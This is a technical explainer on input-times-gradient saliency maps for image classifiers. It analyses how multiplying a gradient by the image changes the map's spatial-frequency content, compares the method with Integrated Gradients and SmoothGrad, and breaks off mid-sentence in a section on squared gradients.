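# Input-times-gradient saliency maps and high-frequency image content

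## Gradient maps, input-times-gradient maps and image frequencies

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognize, such as gazelle, fireboat or electric guitar. A saliency map is an attempt to explain one of those scores. It gives every pixel a number for its importance to the score, so that a user can check whether "gazelle" depended on the animal or on the grass behind it. Input-times-gradient is among the methods that need the least computation, and it multiplies the value of each pixel by the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The resulting maps tend to look crisper than maps of the derivative alone, and researchers disagree about why.

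### From the gradient to the product

The network takes an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, and a colour image has three times as many, since each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Here $x$ is the list, $x_i$ are its entries, and $S(x)$ is the score of one chosen class. Most classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities at the end. Work on saliency maps often uses the raw score instead, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

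The input gradient $g$ is the list of partial derivatives of that score, taken at the given image:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gradient with one pixel of a cat picture. If raising the pixel's red value from 232 to 233, with everything else unchanged, lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%, the gradient for that red value is about −0.1 percentage points per unit. Repeating this for every number in the image would take one run of the network per number, plus one for the original. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass.

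Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list back into a picture by taking the magnitude of each derivative and displaying the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They reasoned that a large magnitude marks a pixel where a very small change would move the score a lot, and that such pixels probably lie on the object. They often do, roughly, but the maps are grainy, with bright specks scattered over places that mean nothing to a human viewer.

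The input-times-gradient map replaces $g_i$ with $x_i \cdot g_i$, or $x \odot g$ for the whole array. The two maps can disagree completely about which pixels matter, as an image of three pixels is enough to show (0 is black and 1 is white):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value $x_i$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Input gradient $g_i$ | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Product $x_i \cdot g_i$ | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

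The gradient is largest in magnitude at pixel 3 and smallest at pixel 1, but multiplying by the input reverses the order. A small change to pixel 3 would affect the score most, yet its product is small because the pixel is nearly black. A signed map keeps the minus sign at pixel 2 and shows the pixel as evidence against the class, while an absolute map drops the sign and makes pixel 2 look almost as supportive as pixel 1.

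The input-times-gradient product first appeared in the literature as a baseline for another method. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) remarked that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved saliency maps, but they devoted most of the paper to their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They compared the two methods on small photographs and on a network trained to detect two DNA patterns occurring together. DeepLIFT picked out both DNA patterns, while the product missed one. For the photographs, they summed the product over the three colour channels and hid the negative values, so these early product maps showed only the positive part of the result.

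They did attach a meaning to the product. Near the image, a straight-line (first-order Taylor) approximation of the score predicts what would happen if every pixel went to zero:

$$S(0) \approx S(x) - \sum_i x_i \, g_i$$

On this reading, $x_i \cdot g_i$ estimates how much the image's score would fall if pixel $i$ were zero. Practitioners had long interpreted linear models this way, multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. But the multiplication seems to have been introduced to saliency maps for the sake of appearance, since Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that its original purpose was to make the maps sharper.

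### Baselines, completeness and Integrated Gradients

Setting a pixel to zero removes information only if zero represents the absence of a signal. The image that represents this absence is called the baseline, written $x'$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for object recognition and advise developers to check that the network gives it a score near zero. But many pipelines subtract the average of the training images from each input, and as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, an input of all zeros is then usually a grey image. An input-times-gradient map assigns zero to any pixel whose value is zero, so it omits black pixels when zero encodes black and mid-grey pixels when zero encodes mid-grey.

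With a baseline in place, one can ask whether the books balance. An attribution method, which gives each pixel a score $a_i$, has the property of completeness if the scores add up to the difference that the image made:

$$\sum_i a_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

The product often fails this test because it extrapolates from the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues use a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the product is 0 even though the input is responsible for the whole output.

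Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the image before multiplying:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. Completeness holds in general for this method, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On a real network, a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that computing it takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

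Input-times-gradient attributions can also add up to more than the function's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½, for a total of 1. Input-times-gradient gives each input 1, for a total of 2. Attribution is always relative to a comparison, so moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients result to (0, 1), even though the function and the input stay the same.

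Sarpong and Commey describe input-times-gradient as a one-step version of Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and add that it satisfies completeness only when the function is linear. That condition is a little too strict, because completeness also holds in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its sums). In such a network, doubling the input doubles the score, and the gradient stays the same all along the line from zero to the image, so averaging it changes nothing and the two methods give the same map. Most working classifiers have bias terms, so for them input-times-gradient is an approximation of Integrated Gradients, of unknown quality. With a baseline of zero, both formulas contain the image as a factor, so a dispute about what that factor does to a map also concerns Integrated Gradients.

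### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

"Crisp" and "grainy" are impressions. Spatial frequency gives them a measurable counterpart: it is how quickly values change from pixel to pixel across an image or a map, counted in cycles per image. The slow shading of a clear sky is a matter of low frequencies, while fur, print and the outline of a roof need high ones. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across, which is what alternating light and dark columns produce. (Some of the literature on saliency maps uses "frequency" in a second sense, for how fast the model's output oscillates as one pixel's value varies. Position in the image plays no part in that.)

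The discrete Fourier transform sorts an image by spatial frequency. It rewrites the array as a sum of regular waves, each with its own spacing and direction. For an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels,

$$x(m,n) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (um + vn)/N}$$

where $x(m,n)$ is the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$, the exponential is compact notation for a wave, and the complex number $F(u,v)$ holds two facts about that wave: how strong it is, and how far it is shifted. The transform loses nothing, since the waves add up to the original image again. The power spectrum keeps only the strengths, squared: $P(u,v) = |F(u,v)|^2$. It therefore measures how much fine detail an array contains and is silent on where the detail lies. An image, its input gradient and their product are all arrays of the same size, so each of them has a power spectrum, and one can compare the three.

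A sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies, including high ones. If the brightness along a row of eight pixels follows one cycle of a sine wave, all the power apart from the average brightness is at one cycle per row. If the first five pixels are instead black and the last three white, about 78% of that power is at one cycle, 13% at two, 2% at three and 7% at four, the highest frequency that eight pixels can carry.

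The transform also treats the row as a ring, so the white end meets the black start and creates a second, false edge. To avoid this, *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026), a study of which image frequencies survive inside vision models, fades each picture out towards its borders before transforming it. It also discards the zero-frequency term, the overall brightness, which would otherwise dominate the rest.

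Everyday photographs have similar power spectra. Power falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly as $1/f^2$, and *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) illustrates this with two very different scenes whose spectra closely match. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged the spectra of 12,000 patches, each 128 pixels square, from a standard collection of photographs. On logarithmic axes, the average followed a straight line with a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. The exponent varies from scene to scene. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for amplitude, the unsquared strength of the waves, with a peak at 1.2. Squaring the amplitude to get power doubles the exponent, so the typical figure for power is about 2.4. People sometimes confuse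 amplitude with power. Kitessa and Zhao, for instance, describe a $1/f$ power spectrum, although these measurements put $1/f$ nearer to the amplitude.

A $1/f^2$ law means that doubling the frequency cuts the power of a typical wave to a quarter. The total power at each frequency falls more slowly, because there are many more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones. In a 224-pixel-square image that followed the law exactly, about half of the power, excluding overall brightness, would lie below 11 cycles per image, a tenth of the way to the limit of 112. With the steeper exponent of 2.4, half would lie below about 4 cycles. So natural images hold most of their power at low spatial frequencies, with the rest spread thinly up to the limit.

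Edges are a plausible source of much of that tail. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes how Ruderman converted a set of grey-scale photographs to pure black and white, leaving only flat patches and the borders between them. The spectrum barely changed, and the measure of its departure from an exact $1/f^2$ law moved from 0.19 to 0.20.

The fine detail in an input-times-gradient map can thus come from the model's gradient, the image, or both. The gradient is itself grainy, and multiplication can carry the image's outlines and texture into the map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the simplest case, in which a border between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues could not say how much of the sharpness in real maps arises this way. Neither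 could Ancona and colleagues, who raised the same doubt while defending the multiplication on other grounds.

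## What multiplying by the image does to a map's spatial frequencies

Part of this dispute is about arithmetic. Multiplying the gradient by the image pixel by pixel changes its frequency content according to a fixed rule, whatever network produced the gradient, and the change can be calculated by hand. The network matters when using the most convenient formulas, because they assume that the gradient is unrelated to the image, which isn't true for any real classifier.

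### Carriers and sidebands

Suppose the gradient varies across the image as a pure wave of 10 cycles, and the brightness of the image as a pure wave of 2 cycles. With $t$ running from 0 at the left border to 1 at the right, school trigonometry gives their product:

$$\cos(2\pi \cdot 10t)\,\cos(2\pi \cdot 2t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi \cdot 8t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi \cdot 12t)$$

The product contains neither original frequency, only their difference, 8, and their sum, 12. AM radio relies on the same identity. In radio terms, the 10-cycle wave is the carrier, and the waves at 8 and 12 cycles are its sidebands.

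Real gradients and images contain many waves each, and every gradient wave pairs up with every image wave. Smith (2007), in *Dual of the Convolution Theorem*, states the general result. Let $X$, $G$ and $Y$ be the Fourier transforms of the image, the gradient and their product, for a single row of $N$ pixels. Then

$$Y(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} G(j)\,X(k-j)$$

where $k-j$ wraps around, so that −1 means $N-1$. The name for this operation is circular convolution. Each gradient wave $j$ becomes the centre of a full copy of the image's spectrum, scaled by the strength of that wave, and the copies add up. They can also partly cancel, since the entries are complex numbers. For a two-dimensional image the sum runs over both directions, and for a colour image the theorem holds in each colour channel separately.

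Multiplying by the image smears the gradient's spectrum by an amount that depends on the picture. A photograph of bare tree trunks, an example from *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, would put sidebands close to each carrier, while one full of leaves would spread them further out. In the previous section's idealised $1/f^2$ photograph, half of the power, excluding overall brightness, lay below 11 cycles per image, so half of the sideband power would fall within 11 cycles per image of the carrier.

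Overall brightness matters more than any of this. If $\mu$ is the mean pixel value, the product splits into two parts:

$$x \odot g = \mu g + (x-\mu)\odot g$$

The first part is the plain gradient map multiplied by a constant, so its spectrum has the same shape as the gradient's. The second part produces all the sidebands. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the squared mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0625. If the gradient is unrelated to the image, the first part therefore contributes four fifths of the product's power on average. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) describes the multiplier as magnifying the sensitivities by a constant factor. The multiplier is constant in that it does not depend on the model's parameters, but it varies from pixel to pixel, and only that variation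 can change the shape of the spectrum.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high pixel-value frequencies. The theorem does not apply to spatial frequencies, and the paper warns readers not to confuse the two.

### An eight-pixel row

A row of eight pixels is small enough to follow by hand:

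$$x = [1,1,1,1,3,3,3,3]$$

It has one edge in the middle and a false one where the ends of the row meet. The table gives the magnitude of each entry in the transform, using the usual convention, as in DSPRelated's *Fourier Theorems for the DFT*, of putting no scaling factor in front of the sum. Entries 5, 6 and 7 mirror entries 3, 2 and 1.

| Array | $k=0$ | $k=1$ and 7 | $k=2$ and 6 | $k=3$ and 5 | $k=4$ |
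|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image $x$ | 16 | 5.23 | 0 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Constant gradient | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its product with $x$ | 16 | 5.23 | 0 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Alternating gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Its product with $x$ | 0 | 2.16 | 0 | 5.23 | 16 |
| Its product with $x-2$ | 0 | 2.16 | 0 | 5.23 | 0 |

In the first case, the model adds up its inputs, so the gradient is 1 at every pixel. The gradient map is constant, and the product is the image itself, $[1,1,1,1,3,3,3,3]$, so every frequency above zero in the product comes from the image. This is the copied edge that Smilkov and colleagues warned about. The copied edge isn't necessarily a mistake, because in this model a pixel of value 3 does add three times as much to the score as a pixel of value 1.

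Now let the gradient alternate: $g = [1,-1,1,-1,1,-1,1,-1]$. That is the finest pattern eight pixels can hold, four cycles, and its transform is 8 at $k=4$ and zero everywhere else. The sum in the convolution theorem has only one term left, and the image's spectrum moves up by four places. The 16 that stood for overall brightness is now at $k=4$, the two entries of 5.23 are at 3 and 5, and the two of 2.16 are at 1 and 7. The product is

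$$x \odot g = [1,-1,1,-1,3,-3,3,-3]$$

In the signed map, the edge appears as a change in contrast, with faint stripes on the left and strong ones on the right. The absolute map is $[1,1,1,1,3,3,3,3]$, which is identical to the image, because all the alternation came from the gradient and taking absolute values removes it.

The third case keeps the alternating gradient and subtracts the mean, 2, from every pixel. A network can absorb such a shift in the bias terms of its first layer, so this can be the same model with the same gradient, fed the same picture in a different encoding. The product becomes

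$$(x-2) \odot g = [-1,1,-1,1,1,-1,1,-1]$$

Removing the image's mean eliminates the spike at $k=4$, which came from multiplying the gradient's wave by that mean. The sidebands are unchanged. In the signed map, the edge still interrupts the pattern, because the two middle pixels have equal values. In the absolute map, the edge is no longer visible because every pixel is 1.

The edge disappears completely only because 1 and 3 are equally far from 2. Subtracting 1, the darkest value in the row, would instead give an absolute map of $[0,0,0,0,2,2,2,2]$, with a starker edge than the original. So the same model and picture can yield an absolute map with a strong edge, a weaker edge or no edge, depending on which brightness counts as zero.

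### A sum rule for mean-square frequency

It would be useful to have one number for how fine a map's detail is, and a rule for what multiplication does to it. Mean-square frequency is a good candidate. It is the average of the squared frequency, with each wave weighted by its power:

$$M(y) = \frac{\sum_k k^2\,|Y(k)|^2}{\sum_k |Y(k)|^2}$$

Here $k$ runs over negative and positive values around zero, so entry 7 in a row of eight counts as −1. Overall brightness, at $k=0$, adds to the denominator but not the numerator.

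The rule is that the two mean-square frequencies add:

$$M(x \odot g) = M(x) + M(g)$$

This result assumes that the image and the gradient are statistically independent, that both are stationary (their statistics are the same at every position), and that all the sidebands fall below the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent.

The derivation uses the ordinary product rule of calculus. Differentiating a wave of $k$ cycles multiplies its amplitude by $2\pi k$, so mean-square frequency is the average squared slope of an array divided by its average squared value, apart from a factor of $4\pi^2$. Write $y = xg$ for the product at one position, so that its slope is $y' = x'g + xg'$. Squaring this and taking averages, written $E$, gives

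$$E[y'^2] = E[x'^2]\,E[g^2] + E[x^2]\,E[g'^2] + 2\,E[xx']\,E[gg']$$

Because the image and the gradient are independent, each average splits into a product of two averages. The last term vanishes because $xx'$ is half the slope of $x^2$, and in a stationary image the average of $x^2$ does not change with position. (The same fact follows from the autocorrelation, the average product of a signal and a shifted copy of itself. Ahmadi (2020), in *Correlation and Power Spectrum of Stationary Processes*, notes that it is an even function for real signals, so if it is smooth, its slope at zero shift must be zero.) Dividing what remains by $E[x^2]\,E[g^2]$ leaves the sum. The result also holds for a single fixed image, as long as the gradient is stationary and independent of the image.

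The two cosines follow the rule. Their mean-square frequencies are 100 and 4, and their product has sidebands at 8 and 12 cycles, so its mean-square frequency is $(64+144)/2 = 104 = 100 + 4$. If the gradient is instead a wave of one cycle, the sidebands fall at 1 and 3 cycles, and the mean-square frequency is $(1+9)/2 = 5 = 4 + 1$.

Raising the mean-square frequency from 100 to 104 raises the typical (root-mean-square) frequency from 10 cycles to 10.2, a change too small to notice. Raising it from 1 to 5 raises the typical frequency from 1 cycle to 2.2. The map therefore gets most of its fine detail from the image when the gradient is smooth, but not when the gradient is rough and already has plenty. Anyone who suspects that a map's high frequencies come from the multiplication has to show first that the gradient had few of them.

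Centring the image makes the product rougher. Subtracting the mean adds no detail, but it removes the power at zero frequency, so the remaining frequencies weigh more in the average. For the image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, total power falls from $0.25 + 0.0625$ to $0.0625$, a fifth of the original, and the mean-square frequency rises from 4 to 20. The two products above would then have mean-square frequencies of 120 and 21 instead of 104 and 5. Subtracting any value other than the mean has a weaker effect, and setting white to zero leaves the image's mean-square frequency at 4.

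The small numbers are for illustration. In a 224-pixel-square photograph that followed the $1/f^2$ law exactly, squaring the frequency would cancel the fall in power, so every wave would contribute equally to the numerator. After centring, the mean-square frequency would be about 1,500, with a square root of 39 cycles, even though half of the power lies below 11 cycles. Mean-square frequency is therefore sensitive to the small share of power at high frequencies, and for natural images it depends heavily on the resolution.

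### At the limit of the pixel grid

The sum rule fails for the alternating gradient in the eight-pixel row. The gradient's mean-square frequency is 16 and the image's is 0.43, so the rule gives 16.4 for their product, but the actual value is 14.4. After centring, the rule gives 18.2 and the actual value is 7.8.

When a gradient is already at the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, aliasing puts both of its sidebands at lower frequencies. On eight pixels, that limit is four cycles. Multiplying a four-cycle gradient by a one-cycle image produces sidebands at $4-1$ and $4+1$ cycles, but a wave of five cycles takes the same values on eight pixels as a wave of three, so both sidebands land at 3.

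White noise is a subtler case. Suppose that each gradient value is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected power spectrum is flat, as *Probability for Data Science* notes for Gaussian noise. Multiplying by a fixed image makes some draws larger and others smaller, but it leaves them independent and still with a mean of zero. The expected power of the product is

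$$E\,|Y(k)|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_i x_i^2$$

The right-hand side does not contain $k$, so the spectrum stays flat after the multiplication, whatever the image shows. As much power moves into each frequency as moves out of it. This makes copying hard to detect with a power spectrum, because the signed map contains the image as a pattern of contrast but the expected spectrum has no trace of it.

A different measure of smoothness covers all of these cases at once, with no condition about aliasing. Let $c$ be the average product of neighbouring values divided by the average squared value, without subtracting the mean. It is close to 1 for a smooth array, 0 when neighbours are unrelated and −1 when they alternate. In terms of the spectrum, $1-c$ is an average over waves in which the weight rises steadily from zero at overall brightness to its maximum at the finest pattern. If the gradient is stationary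 and independent of the image, then, using expected values,

$$c(x \odot g) = c(x)\,c(g)$$

For a photograph, $c(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by the image always pulls the gradient's value of $c$ towards zero. The product therefore gains high frequencies if neighbouring gradient values tend to agree. If neighbours are unrelated, nothing changes, and if they tend to alternate, the product is smoother than the gradient. In the eight-pixel row, $c(x)$ is 0.9, and the alternating gradient's value of $c$ changes from −1 to −0.9.

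Multiplying by the image usually changes $c$ only modestly. In the ideal $1/f^2$ photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, neighbouring pixels have a $c$ of about 0.8 after centring. If the photograph's mean is twice its standard deviation, $c$ is 0.96 without centring. Multiplying a gradient with a $c$ of 0.5 by this photograph would give a map with a $c$ of 0.48 without centring and 0.40 with it.

### Signed maps and absolute maps

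These results are for signed maps, but many published maps show absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that the sign of a gradient depends on context, so it would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one.

Taking absolute values changes the calculation, because the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values. With pixel values of zero or more, the absolute map is $x \odot |g|$. Now it is the gradient's turn to be split into a mean and a remainder. If $m$ is the mean of $|g|$,

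$$x \odot |g| = m x + x \odot (|g| - m)$$

The first term is the image multiplied by the gradient's average value. It vanishes when a signed gradient averages zero, but it is always present with the absolute gradient, whose values cannot cancel. AM receivers recover a broadcast similarly, by discarding the carrier's sign and keeping its strength.

When the gradient is white noise, the two displays have very different spectra. The table shows the expected power for the eight-pixel image and Gaussian gradient values of variance 1.

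| Map | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed product | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Absolute product | 177.5 | 31.9 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Both rows have the same total power once the mirrored entries are counted. The absolute map has far less power at the highest frequency, 14.5 against 40, and the image's edge now stands out from the noise at $k=1$ and, faintly, at $k=3$. Most viewers would find this map crisper, although it has less high-frequency power. Crispness depends on waves lining up to form an edge, which a power spectrum does not record. Evidence that a saliency map is sharper is therefore not evidence that it is higher in frequency, or vice versa.

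A map that hides negative values, as the earliest product maps did, is the average of the signed and absolute maps, because the positive part of any number $y$ is $(y+|y|)/2$. It therefore contains the absolute map's copy of the image.

An experiment on a real network fits this account. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. For input-times-gradient, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute maps still resembled the originals. One would expect this if the model determines the signs and the image determines much of the magnitudes.

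Display software often also caps a map's largest values. A few pixels tend to have gradients far above the rest, which can make the map almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. A single bright pixel has a flat spectrum, so capping such outliers removes power at every frequency, including the highest. Two groups could therefore compute the same map but measure different spectra if they prepare it differently for display.

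### Gradients that depend on the image

The convolution theorem and the split into mean and remainder hold for any two arrays, but the sum rule and the rule for neighbours also require the arrays to be independent. Independence can't be assumed here, because the network computes the gradient at the same image that multiplies it.

Adebayo and colleagues analyse a simple network that shows how the gradient depends on the image. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU to each result, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, the ones that the ReLU did not set to zero. In a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active units changes at the image's edges, so the gradient has edges in the same places even before it is multiplied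 by the image.

The eight-pixel row can show the same thing with a smaller filter. Let each unit subtract a pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and count the ReLU's slope at zero as zero. Only the unit that straddles the step from 1 to 3 is active, the score is 2, and

$$g = [0,0,0,-1,1,0,0,0], \qquad x \odot g = [0,0,0,-1,3,0,0,0]$$

Here the gradient already marks the edge, and multiplying by the image only gives one side of it more weight. The neighbour measure is −0.5 for the gradient and 0.9 for the image. It would be −0.45 for their product if the two were independent, but it is actually −0.3.

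In larger networks, the direction of the error depends on where the gradient is strong. Assuming independence means replacing the average of $x'^2 g^2$ with the product of the averages of $x'^2$ and $g^2$. If the gradient is largest at the image's edges, the true average is higher than this product, which pushes the map's mean-square frequency above the sum of the image's and the gradient's. A gradient that is strongest in flat regions has the opposite effect. The term in $xx'gg'$ may also be nonzero, with either sign.

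Stationarity is doubtful as well. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes the power law of natural images as a property of image sets in aggregate, and a single photograph with sky above and grass below has different statistics in different places. Gradients also often contain a fixed grid. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) found checkerboard patterns in the gradients of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and traced them to the layers that shrink the image. A checkerboard is the two-dimensional version of the alternating row. To the extent that a gradient consists of a checkerboard, the sum rule fails through aliasing, and multiplying by the image moves power to lower spatial frequencies.

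The order of operations also matters when filtering out such a pattern. Muzellec and colleagues tried removing high frequencies from the gradient before computing the map and, as a comparison, from the finished map. In the eight-pixel row, removing the four-cycle wave from the alternating gradient makes the gradient, and therefore the product, zero everywhere. Removing it from the finished product leaves $[-1,1,-1,1,1,-1,1,-1]$, the same map that came from centring the image.

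## The other meaning of frequency: how the output varies with a pixel's value

The frequencies in the previous section describe how pixel values vary across the image. Pixel-value frequency describes how the class score varies as one pixel changes gradually from black to white while the rest of the image stays fixed. If the score is plotted against the pixel's value, a curve that bends gently contains only low pixel-value frequencies, while one that rises and falls many times contains high ones. With black at 0 and white at 1, a frequency of 20 means the score rises and falls 20 times between black and white.

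Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish "image frequency", the spatial kind, from "response frequency", which describes how the output varies with a pixel's value, and study only the second. For small pictures of handwritten digits, the output is a function of 784 pixel values and has a response frequency along each one. If the output has strong high frequencies along some pixel, a small change to that pixel can change the output a lot. They connect this with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They also found that networks often learn low response frequencies early in training and high ones later.

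### Why the derivative favours fast wobbles

The Fourier transform works on this curve just as it works on a row of pixels. Write $f(x)$ for the score as a function of one pixel's value $x$:

$$f(x) = \int \hat f(\omega)\, e^{i2\pi\omega x}\, d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is the pixel-value frequency, and $\hat f(\omega)$ holds the strength and shift of the corresponding wave. Differentiating with respect to $x$ affects only the exponential, which brings down a factor of $i2\pi\omega$:

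$$f'(x) = \int i2\pi\omega\, \hat f(\omega)\, e^{i2\pi\omega x}\, d\omega$$

The $i$ shifts each wave by a quarter of a cycle, and the $2\pi\omega$ magnifies it in proportion to its frequency. Differentiation is therefore a high-pass filter, meaning that it amplifies high frequencies more than low ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues see this as a reason why plain gradient maps look scattered and noisy.

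Suppose the score follows a large slow wave with a small ripple on top:

$$f(x) = \sin(2\pi x) + 0.1\sin(40\pi x)$$

$$f'(x) = 6.28\cos(2\pi x) + 12.57\cos(40\pi x)$$

The ripple has a tenth of the slow wave's amplitude but 20 times its frequency, so its slope is twice as large. The ripple has 1% of the slow wave's power in the output, but four times its power in the gradient.

This makes the gradient at a single point unreliable. At $x = 0$ the two slopes add up to 18.8. At $x = 0.025$, about six steps higher on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the ripple's slope has reversed and the total is −6.4. In a signed gradient map, this pixel would go from strongly positive to negative after a brightness change few viewers would notice.

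Smilkov and colleagues looked for such behaviour in a real classifier. They moved a photograph slightly in a random direction, so that the start and end looked identical to a human and the network classified every image in between correctly. Along the way, they tracked the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. These changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole gradient. Their plot covers only one pixel and one path, and every pixel moved at once, so it illustrates the fluctuation but does not measure its frequency.

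### Explainer, perturbation and summary

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe many explanation methods using three components. The explainer is the quantity computed on each image, usually the gradient. The perturbation distribution determines which altered versions of the image are used. The summary statistic combines the results into one map by averaging either the values or their squares.

| Method | Explainer | Perturbation distribution | Summary statistic |
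|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient | None: the image itself | Mean |
| Input-times-gradient | Image times gradient | None: the image itself | Mean |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | Image plus Gaussian noise | Mean |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient | Image plus Gaussian noise | Mean of squares |
| Integrated Gradients | Image minus baseline, times gradient | Points spread evenly from baseline to image | Mean |

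In this scheme, "none" means a Dirac distribution, which puts all the probability on a single point. Its Fourier transform has the same magnitude at every frequency, so it doesn't dampen high frequencies to offset the derivative's factor of $\omega$.

### Gaussian noise as a filter

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced, makes $n$ noisy copies of an image, computes the gradient on each and averages the results:

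$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range generally gave good maps, and that averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference.

Averaging a wave over Gaussian noise leaves its frequency alone but reduces its strength by a factor of $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. Fast waves suffer most, because the noise carries the pixel across several crests and troughs that cancel. Combined with the derivative, the total factor has magnitude

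$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

SmoothGrad's response is small at low frequencies because of the derivative and at high frequencies because of the noise, so it acts as a band-pass filter. The response peaks at $1/(2\pi\sigma)$, or about $0.16/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 10% noise, SmoothGrad responds most to waves in the output that complete about 1.6 cycles as a pixel's value goes from black to white.

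For the score with the ripple, noise of only 2% changes the gradient's sign at $x = 0.025$. The plain gradient there is −6.4, while the averaged gradient is +5.6, close to the slow wave's slope of 6.2. Mehrpanah and colleagues show similar sign changes in maps of ResNet-50, where some pixels have one sign without noise and the opposite sign at a high noise level.

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove that a SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient of a different model, whose score at each image is the original score averaged over noisy versions of that image. They also bound how quickly the map can change as the image changes. If the original score never exceeds $F$ in size, the bound is $2F/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so adding more noise lowers the bound. SmoothGrad averages many gradients for each pixel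 separately, so it does not blur the map across neighbouring pixels.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average as a Taylor series and found the original gradient plus a series of its higher derivatives, with no term that they recognized as smoothing. But the series is the smoothing. For one pixel, it begins

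$$f' + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f''' + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)} + \dots$$

Every two extra derivatives multiply a wave by $-(2\pi\omega)^2$, so the series multiplies the wave's slope by $1 - 2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2 + \tfrac12(2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2)^2 - \dots$, which is the expansion of $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$.

### Squared gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues concentrate on squared gradients, for which they give the formula

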